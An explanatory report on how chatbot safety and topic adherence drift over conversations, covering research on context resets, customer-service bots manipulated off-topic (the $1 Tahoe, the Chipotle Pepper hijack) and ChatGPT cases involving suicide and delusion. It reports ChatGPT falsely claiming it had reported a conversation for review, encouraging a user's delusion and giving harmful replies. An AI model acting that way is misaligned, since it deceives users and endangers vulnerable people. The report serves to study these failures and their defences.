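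The subject of a conversation can matter in a similar way. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its usual helpful-assistant manner from other personas. The researchers tested three open models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with leading commercial and open models playing the users. They stayed close to their usual manner when discussing coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, though nobody was trying to make them misbehave.

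Models that moved away from the assistant manner did not always become harmful. In a separate test, the further a model had moved, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. A model playing an angel was about as far from its usual manner as one playing a demon, but it behaved much better.

The experiment also complicates the case for restarting conversations. The user's latest message predicted the model's position fairly well, explaining 53 to 77% of the variation, but poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If the latest message matters most, a fresh session won't help much when a distressed user returns immediately to the same subject. The history may still affect the model indirectly, because what the user writes depends on how the conversation has gone.

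There is also some evidence that drift levels off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far several open models' word predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1 as the same conversation went on. In simulated shopping and flight-booking conversations, the difference stayed within a fairly narrow range from early turns to late ones. A turn limit would do little to reduce a difference already present near the start. But this study measured distance from another model, and a model could stay at the same distance while its replies became more or less harmful. Salmani and Lewis measured harm directly and found that the decline slowed after the sixth reply but did not stop.

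### Asking a model to forget, and making it forget

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) provides the clearest test of how much conversation history a system needs to remove if that history causes the trouble. It covers seven open models and two sets of 500 factual questions. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer more and more strongly. Shnaidman then tried various ways of undoing the pressure and compared the model's answers with those it gave in a clean conversation. A model passed on a set of questions only if its accuracy and the probabilities it gave to the possible answers returned almost to their original levels.

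| Attempted repair | Passed, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction tells the model to disregard it | 2 |
| The model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the history | 11 |
| A factual restatement of the task replaces the history | 12 |
| The system deletes the history or cuts out the pressure | 14 |

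One of the worst cases was the smallest Qwen model on the harder questions. It gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% in a clean conversation and 93% after the pressure. When the user asked it to ignore everything they had said, the probability fell only to 73%. Some larger models almost recovered on the easier questions.

Removing some of the user's pressure only partly reduced the bias. In five of the most affected cases, the wrong answer's probability was on average 46 percentage points too high after the user asked for a reset. Cutting the most insistent message reduced this excess to 41 points, and cutting the two most insistent reduced it to 28. The excess fell to zero only when all the pressure was removed. Neutral conversations did not produce this bias, so again length was not the cause. Shnaidman could not separate the effect of the user's claims from that of the model's own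 earlier answers, because the history contained both.

This is good evidence that a turn limit can help by clearing the context. Telling the model to start afresh is a poor substitute. However, the experiment used multiple-choice questions and models of at most 14 billion parameters, and a model that recovers its factual accuracy won't necessarily recover its willingness to refuse.

Milder measures can still have some effect. Dongre and colleagues found that reminding a model of the user's goal lowered the level at which drift settled, from 20.4 to 17.6 on their scale for one Llama model. Trusted evidence worked much better in Shnaidman's experiment, where adding reliable information about the correct answer and leaving the history in place raised average accuracy from 37% to 93%. That information came from the answer key, so the result is a best case, and it is hard to see what the equivalent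 would be for a user who keeps asking for something harmful.

Deleting a conversation's history also removes information the user needs. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replayed real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5 judge the replies. The replies were much worse without any history, but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full text. About 36% of the users' later messages made sense on their own, so restarting before one of those would do little harm.

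In the snowball problem and others like it, the model's own earlier replies seem to cause most of the harm. When Laban and Hayashi's simulated user repeated all the instructions at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59 to 77. It scored 91 when given the same instructions without the earlier conversation. The researchers therefore advise users who are stuck to ask the chatbot to consolidate what they have told it, and then to start a new conversation with the result.

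Software can do this automatically. *ERGO* (2025) reports a 56.6% improvement in performance from rewriting the context whenever the model's word predictions became unusually uncertain. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a separate analyser that works out the task from the user's messages alone, checks the model's earlier replies against that task and rebuilds the conversation. This raised the success rate from 15.8% to 64.4% on coding problems chosen for their difficulty. When the analyser could also read the model's replies while working out the task, the results were sometimes worse than with no intervention.

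The same researchers ran a customer-service test in which the model used software tools. Removing all the model's earlier turns reduced its success rate to zero, because those turns held the only record of what it had already done. The researchers' own method avoided this failure but did no better than keeping the full conversation.

These repairs mostly keep the user's messages and discard the model's. This suits a coding task that the model misunderstood, but is probably wrong when the user's messages are the problem, as they were for Shnaidman, because a faithful summary of fifty harmful requests still contains the request. A safety reset therefore needs to drop or neutralise more of what the user said, which users will find more disruptive.

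### Why ratings of single replies miss drift

Developers could try to prevent drift through training instead. But Salmani and Lewis point out that safety training mostly uses short examples and isolated replies, so the reward model has to extrapolate once a chatbot has made several concessions.

Rating more late replies would fill this gap, but someone who rates only the current reply would still miss any trouble it causes later. Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and the model can either refuse firmly or refuse while offering some harmless background. Raters prefer the background by 0.3 points because it is more helpful. But suppose it also raises the chance of a harmful reply from 1% to 5% at each of the next ten turns, and each harmful reply loses 5 points. The added expected loss is 10 × 0.04 × 5 = 2 points, far more than the 0.3 gained.

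Something similar may happen even without a harmful request. Chen and colleagues note that rewarding a chatbot only for its next reply reinforces the habit of answering too early. A complete answer looks more helpful than a question about missing details, even when the question would have led to a better result three turns later.

A score for the whole conversation would include these delayed effects, but one score for 50 replies doesn't identify which reply caused the trouble. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Scoring whole conversations is also expensive, because collecting 10,000 scores for conversations of that length means generating 500,000 replies, and human raters would have to read them all. Chen and colleagues list several methods that extend RLHF to longer conversations by scoring either the whole exchange or individual turns, but they consider credit assignment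 and cost serious obstacles.

### Training on whole conversations

Chen and colleagues used no ratings. They first used supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details until it has all the information. They then used the model as its own teacher, giving one copy all the information in a single message and the other the same information piece by piece, in a conversation that included its own earlier replies. They trained the second copy to match the first copy's word probabilities in its final answer. The model could already solve the problem, so this training needed no stronger teacher or human judge.

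This closed between 75% and 100% of the gap on mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.5% it had originally scored with everything in one message. Supervised fine-tuning alone had reached 55.6%. Instructing the models to wait for all the information did little. A small amount of extra training on database and software tasks also recovered most of the loss on those tasks. Training therefore seems able to correct most of the tendency to get lost in a conversation, at least when simulated users are cooperative and the task has a checkable answer.

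The evidence on safety is thinner. *SafeMT* (2025) tested models that read images as well as text, and found that harmful replies generally increased as dialogues grew from two turns to eight. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trained small models of this type on multi-turn dialogues and then ran the same test. Attacks succeeded less often at every length, and one model's overall safety score rose from 0.50 to 0.81 on a scale where higher is safer. Eight turns is far fewer than the 51 replies that Salmani and Lewis followed, so it is unclear how long this protection would last in longer conversations.

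## Customer-service chatbots that left their subject

A shop or delivery company usually wants its chatbot to answer questions about its business and decline everything else. The model behind the chatbot can often write code and poetry too, because developers trained it to help with almost anything. In the best-known failures, customers got these chatbots to leave their subject within a few messages, so long conversations were not the problem.

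### A one-dollar car and a rude poem

In December 2023, the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, had a chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. Several people noticed that it would do more than discuss the dealer's cars. According to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*, it helped with programming and recommended Fords.

Chris Bakke got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a full-size SUV, for a dollar. According to MotorBiscuit, he first told the chatbot how to end each of its replies, then got it to accept the price in a reply that called the offer legally binding. This took about two turns, so even Microsoft's five-turn limit for Bing Chat would not have prevented it. The dealer did not honour the deal, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026).

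The sale was hardly off-topic, since a car dealer's chatbot is supposed to discuss cars. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) reports a similar case. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, posed as a manager and negotiated $1,333 off a smaller Chevrolet, plus a dinner and a weekend at a luxury resort. The dealer took the chatbot down. A filter that checks only the subject might let both conversations through, so the dealer also needed a rule, enforced outside the model, that the chatbot could not agree to prices.

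In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was looking for a missing parcel, and the delivery company DPD's chatbot could not put him through to a person. He asked it for a joke instead, Fortune (2024) reported. It went on to write a poem about how terrible DPD was, swear at him and call itself useless. DPD told TechInformed that it had used AI in its customer chat successfully for years and that an error had occurred after a system update.

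Press reports describe Beauchamp making only a few requests, for a person, a joke, a poem and some swearing. If each took one message, the chatbot had left its subject by the second turn and had written the poem and sworn by the fourth. His attempts to find the parcel would add a few turns. A five-turn limit might therefore have stopped the poem, but only because he would have used up his turns on a legitimate problem that the chatbot couldn't solve.

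### Chipotle, Gap and Woolworths

These failures continued as models improved. In March 2026, users found that Pepper, the ordering chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would answer programming questions and write Python code. CX Foundation reports that Chipotle soon stopped it from having irrelevant conversations. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how one developer worked out how Pepper's website communicated with the underlying system, and another connected that system to a popular coding tool so that programmers could use it for free. Chipotle changed its software to block this too.

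In December 2025 Sierra, a company that builds customer-service chatbots, apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after Gap's chatbot answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* says that Sierra blamed a "bad actor" who had been attacking more than a dozen of its clients' chatbots. But a chatbot may leave its subject after a single message, without an elaborate attack. When a reporter for The Information asked the chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20, it recommended two or three bottles.

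Olive, the telephone assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, went off topic during ordinary calls. In February 2026, callers reported that it asked for their date of birth and then started talking about its mother. A user quoted in the Taipei Times (2026) also complained of "fake banter" and fake typing sounds. According to The Sizzle, the company said the family stories were deliberately scripted, and it removed them.

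Neither a limit on users nor a filter on their messages could have prevented this, because Olive itself had asked for the date of birth. Customer ratings had not exposed the problem either. In Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, a spokesperson says that feedback on Olive had been very positive and that many customers had remarked on its personality.

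### Instructions that define the subject

The simplest guardrail is a system prompt that sets out what the model may discuss and how to decline the rest. Lei, Gumma and colleagues tested how well this works in *OffTopicEval* (2025). They wrote detailed instructions for 21 chatbots, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and ran them on 20 open models and six commercial ones. Each chatbot received 50 legitimate questions in English and 3,351 off-topic ones from a collection of factual exam questions. Another model then rewrote the off-topic questions to look relevant to the chatbot's job without changing the correct answers.

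| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

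The best models of 2025 could follow such instructions quite well, and newer ones may do better. But a company may choose a small, cheap model for customer service, and the smaller models often answered off-topic questions or refused legitimate ones. GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of legitimate questions. Letting a model reason before it answered did not reliably help. It raised one Qwen model's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions from 82% to 99.5% and cut another's from 97% to 38%.

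These rates are evidence that the same instructions can work well on one model and fail on another, so a company should repeat its tests whenever it changes models. They don't predict how often a shop's chatbot will go wrong, because real customers seldom send exam questions.

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder of the system prompt after every user message. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of the disguised questions and still accepted 98% of the legitimate ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 57% of legitimate questions, down from 97%. In Hindi, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 67% to 19%.

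### A separate check on each message

A company can instead have a second model compare each message with the chatbot's stated purpose. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a classifier of this kind that Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used internally since September 2024. The classifier uses the system prompt and the user's message to estimate the probability that the message is off-topic. The company chooses the threshold above which the chatbot declines to answer.

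A new chatbot has no real conversations to learn from, so the researchers had GPT-4o write system prompts with matching on-topic and off-topic messages. They trained two small classifiers on some of these examples and tested them on 17,201 others. The last column below is calculated from the published precision (the share of flagged messages that were off-topic) and recall (the share of off-topic messages caught), assuming that half the test messages were off-topic, as in the full dataset.

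| Method | Off-topic messages caught | Legitimate messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier that reads both texts together | 99% | 1% |
| Small classifier that reads them separately | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate classifier | 99% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic messages | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini, told to refuse off-topic messages | 91% | 16% |
| Similarity between the two texts | 42% | 1% |

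The small classifiers take about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics processor, so cost and delay are not serious obstacles. The accuracy figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test examples. When Llama 3.1 wrote the test messages, the better classifier's recall fell to 94%.

The classifier also evaluates one message at a time, and Chua and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. This is a weakness in customer service, because the classifier could easily flag a message like "The second one, please", which makes no sense without the chatbot's previous reply.

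### A 1% error rate when most customers are honest

Half the messages in the test were off-topic, but the share is presumably much smaller in a real shop. The table shows the results for 100,000 messages if the classifier catches 99% of off-topic messages and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones.

| Share of messages that are off-topic | Off-topic messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
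|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |

When one message in a hundred is off-topic, half of the messages the chatbot refuses are legitimate. If errors are independent, a customer who sends ten legitimate messages has a 9.6% chance of having at least one refused.

The filter's errors will tend to affect the same customers repeatedly, because someone with an oddly worded problem is likely to trip the filter again when trying to explain it. In January 2025 a chatbot at the British bank Virgin Money told off a customer for typing "virgin", a word customers can hardly avoid because it is part of the bank's name (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*).

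The company may do better to soften the chatbot's response to flagged messages than to raise the threshold, which would let more off-topic messages through. If the chatbot wrongly flags an honest customer's message, asking "Is this about an order?" wastes a few seconds of the customer's time, but ending the session may lose the customer. The gentler response is enough for most off-topic requests, such as one for a joke.

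### Training on examples of distraction

Developers can also train the model itself to stay on its subject. Ordinary user ratings are poorly suited to this, since someone who gets free Python code from a restaurant's chatbot has good reason to click thumbs-up. Meta's model for predicting which replies users would mark with a heart likewise tended to give justified refusals low scores. Paid raters also need to see the company's instructions to tell when a correct answer is off-topic.

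*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) used supervised fine-tuning instead. The NVIDIA researchers generated 1,080 conversations in nine fields, such as banking and travel. For each conversation, they used a language model to help write five distractors, which are user messages meant to lead the chatbot away from its task. They trained a 43-billion-parameter model to decline these messages and answer the rest, and kept the banking conversations out of training to use as the test.

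The model deflected 23% of the distractors in the banking conversations before this training and 99% after it. The researchers then asked two experts to write harder distractors for 20 of the conversations. The untrained model deflected 10% of these and the trained model 75%. A version trained on conversations from a different model, Mixtral, deflected 95%, but it also wrongly refused 3.3% of ordinary messages, compared with 0.5% for the first trained model.

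The experts' distractors were harder partly because they stayed closer to the conversation. A customer booking a flight to Miami might ask about the best beaches there, which is less obviously off-topic than asking for a good book. About a third of the experts' distractors mainly broke the rule about which subjects were allowed, compared with two-thirds of the generated ones. Most of the experts' other distractors broke rules about the order of the conversation, forbidden subjects or tone. The Tahoe and the DPD poem were failures of this less obvious kind, so a high score on plainly irrelevant questions would have been weak evidence that a chatbot could avoid them.

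More recent work uses activation steering, which tries to change a model's behaviour without retraining it by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity as it generates text. *EnSToM* (2025) applies this technique to the NVIDIA conversations and varies its strength according to the model's uncertainty. *Steering to Say No* (2026) extends it to models that process images, and reports a better balance between proper and excessive refusals than rival methods.

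Lei and colleagues got more modest results from steering. In their bank helper, steering raised a small Qwen model's refusals of disguised questions from 24% to 45%, while acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 97% to 91%. These results came from the best settings they found in a search, so a company should probably expect weaker results.

### What a turn limit can still do

Sreedhar and colleagues also placed distractors at different points in 20 conversations. The table gives the share that the model answered instead of deflecting.

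| Model | First | Third | Fifth | Seventh | Ninth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA model before training | 22% | 53% | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| Mixtral | 26% | 37% | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14% | 15% | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| NVIDIA model after training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

Shorter conversations were safer, but training helped far more than any practical limit could. Elsewhere, the researchers count the user's message and the chatbot's reply as separate turns. If they did the same here, the ninth position is the user's fifth message, and a five-turn limit would have prevented none of these failures.

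Restarting the conversation may be more useful after a chatbot has already answered a question it should have refused. Lei and colleagues had several models act as a human-resources assistant and answer one disguised question, then asked them another. Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%, and Mistral's from 93% to 29%. Clearing the conversation should remove that effect, but only after the first failure.

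The stronger argument for a turn limit is that it reduces cost. Long sessions are disproportionately expensive because the model processes all the earlier text again for each reply. If every turn adds 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model must process about 2.5 million tokens in a session of 100 turns, but only 275,000 if those turns are split into ten sessions of 10. The saving is smaller when a provider can store and reuse the results of processing the earlier text.

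It is unclear how much money Chipotle could have lost. CX Foundation says the company risked spending significant sums on Pepper's answers, while a law professor told Gizmodo that the activity did not meaningfully affect its costs. Neither gives a figure. Whatever the amount, a limit of, say, 20 turns a day would make Pepper nearly useless as a free programming assistant, and most people playing with it would give up. The company would have to apply the limit to each account rather than each session, because a program can open new sessions automatically. It would also need to restrict message length.

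A conversation limit can also send the customer to a person instead of ending the chat. Beauchamp asked for a joke only after DPD's chatbot had failed to connect him with a person. If DPD had transferred him after two or three unsuccessful attempts, he would have had less reason to experiment and a better chance of finding his parcel.

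## ChatGPT in long conversations with people in crisis

ChatGPT usually can't transfer a user to a person, as a delivery company can with a frustrated customer, even though some of its users are suicidal or losing touch with reality. Two cases from spring 2025, a teenager's death and a man's month-long delusion, led to lawsuits against OpenAI. The company has since admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It has tried several remedies, most of which don't end the conversation.

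### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. Within a few months he was telling it about his anxiety and then about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his devices and sued OpenAI on 26 August. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

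Most of the public details come from Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the revised version of the Raines' suit. These details are allegations that no trial has tested. They include claims that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system estimated the probability that each message contained self-harm content. It flagged 377 messages, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but OpenAI never stopped a conversation. The Raines' lawyers contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books. But declining a single request, as ChatGPT did in their example, is easier than deciding when to end a conversation with someone in distress.

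Adam's use of ChatGPT grew as fast as the number of flagged messages. According to the complaint, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If a "chat" here means one message from Adam, flagged messages made up roughly 1% of the total in both periods. Counting the flagged messages would therefore have revealed a roughly tenfold increase that tracking only their share of the total would have missed.

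The last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm, although the earlier conversations would have made its meaning clear. A classifier that scores one item at a time can easily miss this kind of context.

Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update of late April, so that update played no part in his death. He was using earlier versions of GPT-4o.

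### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, who is also suing OpenAI, spent nearly a month in May 2025 in a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged. ChatGPT told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. With his permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that the company could have detected the problem, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag at the time.

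When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It assured him that it had, and that people would review the case as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not make such reports. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he complained again, the team sent general advice about false answers and suggested giving bad replies a thumbs-down.

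A thumbs-down on one reply would have been of little use to Brooks, whose complaint was about the cumulative effect of thousands of replies. He also could have given it only after he stopped believing what ChatGPT told him. Before then, he may well have rated the same replies highly.

Other cases have developed similarly. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues reviewed press reports of 17 people with delusions linked to chatbots. Some had started with ordinary practical tasks and gradually become fixated, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Journalists tend to report the most dramatic cases, so the review does not show how common this is. Dohnány and colleagues, writing in *Nature Mental Health*, propose a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases strengthen each other over a long interaction. In simulations, they have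 shown that such a loop can amplify beliefs. If they are right, some of the drift happens in the user, and clearing the chatbot's context will not undo it.

### The lawsuits and OpenAI's defence

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025) reported that OpenAI first responded to the Raines' suit by expressing sympathy and saying it was reviewing the filing. Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, including Brooks's. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought 12 cases together under one judge and paused them until that judge was appointed. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it.

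Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. In August he approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the number of cases had grown to 33. Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI separately, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

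OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The distinction matters because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The families reply that OpenAI's design choices, such as encouraging emotional intimacy, are product defects. The question was still open in December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on the litigation. Even if OpenAI wins this point, the plaintiffs can still argue negligence.

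In a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make when the company's own systems have detected a threat. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police.

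### What OpenAI admitted

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its own rules.

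The word "degrade" is slightly misleading, because a long conversation changes only the text in the context, not the model. OpenAI gave no explanation or figures, but its admission is consistent with the results of the controlled experiments on drift.

The Raines' lawyers cite the safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test that used single prompts and 73.5% on one that used conversations of several turns. They conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on isolated questions. The gap between the scores measures the effect of longer conversations only if the questions in both tests were equally difficult, which the lawyers do not show in the complaint.

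Some of the alleged failures may have come from OpenAI's rules rather than from drift. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI changed its written rules in May 2024 so that ChatGPT would no longer simply refuse to discuss self-harm. Under the new rules, it was to give users space to feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". If so, ChatGPT was following its rules when it kept talking to Adam, and the same rules would have applied in a new session.

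OpenAI's post also describes a user who has gone two nights without sleep and says they have concluded from this that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as playful and explore the idea, which could reinforce the belief after only one message.

### Break reminders and rerouting

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest a break during very long sessions, something that some laws now require of companion chatbots. A break may help a tired user, but if they return to the same conversation an hour later, the text that was weakening the safeguards is still in the context. Brooks must have stopped to sleep and eat many times during his month with ChatGPT, yet his delusion persisted.

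OpenAI also began to move sensitive conversations to safer models. The user can keep talking, and if the new model receives the whole conversation, it can still read the earlier warning signs. But it also reads any bad replies the first model gave, so rerouting works only if the second model is less easily influenced by them. A classifier also has to detect that the conversation has become sensitive.

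### The October 2025 update

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies, rated the model's replies and advised on what makes a good one. This training also used human judgements, but they came from people who could recognise a reply that pleases a patient while making them worse.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how often automated judges found that the model behaved as intended in three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

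| Subject | GPT-5 before the update | GPT-5 after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings improved much less than the automated score. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies about severe mental health symptoms from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, whereas the automated score implies 89% fewer than from the earlier GPT-5. OpenAI had already described the earlier GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o, so the improvement over GPT-4o should have been the larger one. The clinicians may have judged harder conversations or applied stricter standards. Or the automated scores may be too high, because OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its progress.

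The clinicians also disagreed with one another. Pairs of clinicians gave the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Expert ratings are better evidence than thumbs-up clicks, but they still give the model an unclear target in the hardest cases.

OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, based on a test built from situations likely to cause failures. OpenAI didn't say whether this was the share of conversations without a failure or the share of good replies. If 95% of conversations had no failure, one in 20 had at least one. If 95% of replies were good and failures were independent, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 92% chance of including a bad reply.

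Even a low failure rate would affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* mentions 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, after these changes. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced the suit in October. A single case, untested in court, can't show whether the update reduced deaths overall. But if the family's account is accurate, several weeks passed between the first clear warning and his death, so ChatGPT would have needed to consider what he had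 said earlier.

### Notes that carry warning signs between conversations

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or others (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT can consult them in a later conversation if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them to personalise replies.

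Such a note can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question that people planning to harm themselves are ten times as likely to ask as other people. If ChatGPT has no other information about the user and starts from OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, the question raises the probability of danger to only 1.5%, and an ordinary answer is reasonable. If a note from last week had already put the probability at 30%, the same question raises it to 81%, and an ordinary answer is reckless.

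OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to better use warning signs within a conversation. It reported improvements in "safe-response performance" on tests designed to resemble high-risk situations. The gains across conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI did not give the safe-response rates before or after the changes, but because no rate can exceed 100%, the size of each improvement limits how high the starting rate could have been.

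| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible starting rate if the gain is relative | Highest possible starting rate if it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Self-harm, across conversations | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Harm to others, across conversations | 52% | 66% | 48% |

On either reading, at least a third of the replies in the long self-harm conversations fell short before the changes. The true share could be much higher. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 20% to 30%, which leaves seven unsafe replies in ten, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves one in ten.

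This is hard to reconcile with the 95% reliability that OpenAI had reported for long conversations seven months earlier. The most likely explanation is that the tests measured different things. The October post mentions conversations in which the user asks for self-harm instructions. The May tests examined whether ChatGPT noticed that something said earlier had changed the meaning of a later request. This is harder because the later request may look innocent. ChatGPT could evidently do well at refusing explicit requests and still miss many that were dangerous only in light of earlier messages.

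OpenAI also didn't report how many conversations it tested, how long they were, or how long it keeps the notes. Adler warns that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company", and the missing baselines are a good reason to take this warning seriously.

The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score is a concern because an error can affect the user's later conversations. If a note records a novelist's research as a personal plan, ChatGPT may treat the novelist's next few questions with unwarranted suspicion. OpenAI found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring about most users, but it is weak evidence about the few whom a note describes wrongly.

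### What a turn limit would have done

At the peak, according to Edelson PC, Adam and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages a day, or about 325 turns. Under Bing Chat's original limit of five turns per session, he could have had the same number of turns by starting 65 sessions a day. Bing's daily limit of 50 turns, however, would have cut his use by about 85%. Less contact might have weakened his dependence on ChatGPT, but he could still have had dangerous exchanges every day and switched to another chatbot after reaching the limit.

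Clearing the context would have removed the earlier replies that made further bad replies more likely. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT responds correctly when someone first mentions suicidal intent, so it should do so again if the user repeats this in a new session. But clearing the context does harm if the user doesn't repeat it, because the new session then starts with a question that looks ordinary, as Adam's last image did to the classifier.

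ChatGPT's usual memory feature does not solve this. The complaint alleges that the feature stored Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline", and that OpenAI designed it to keep him engaged. Whatever OpenAI intended, a memory that helps a chatbot sound like a close friend can carry a user's emotional attachment from old conversations into a new one without making the chatbot more careful.

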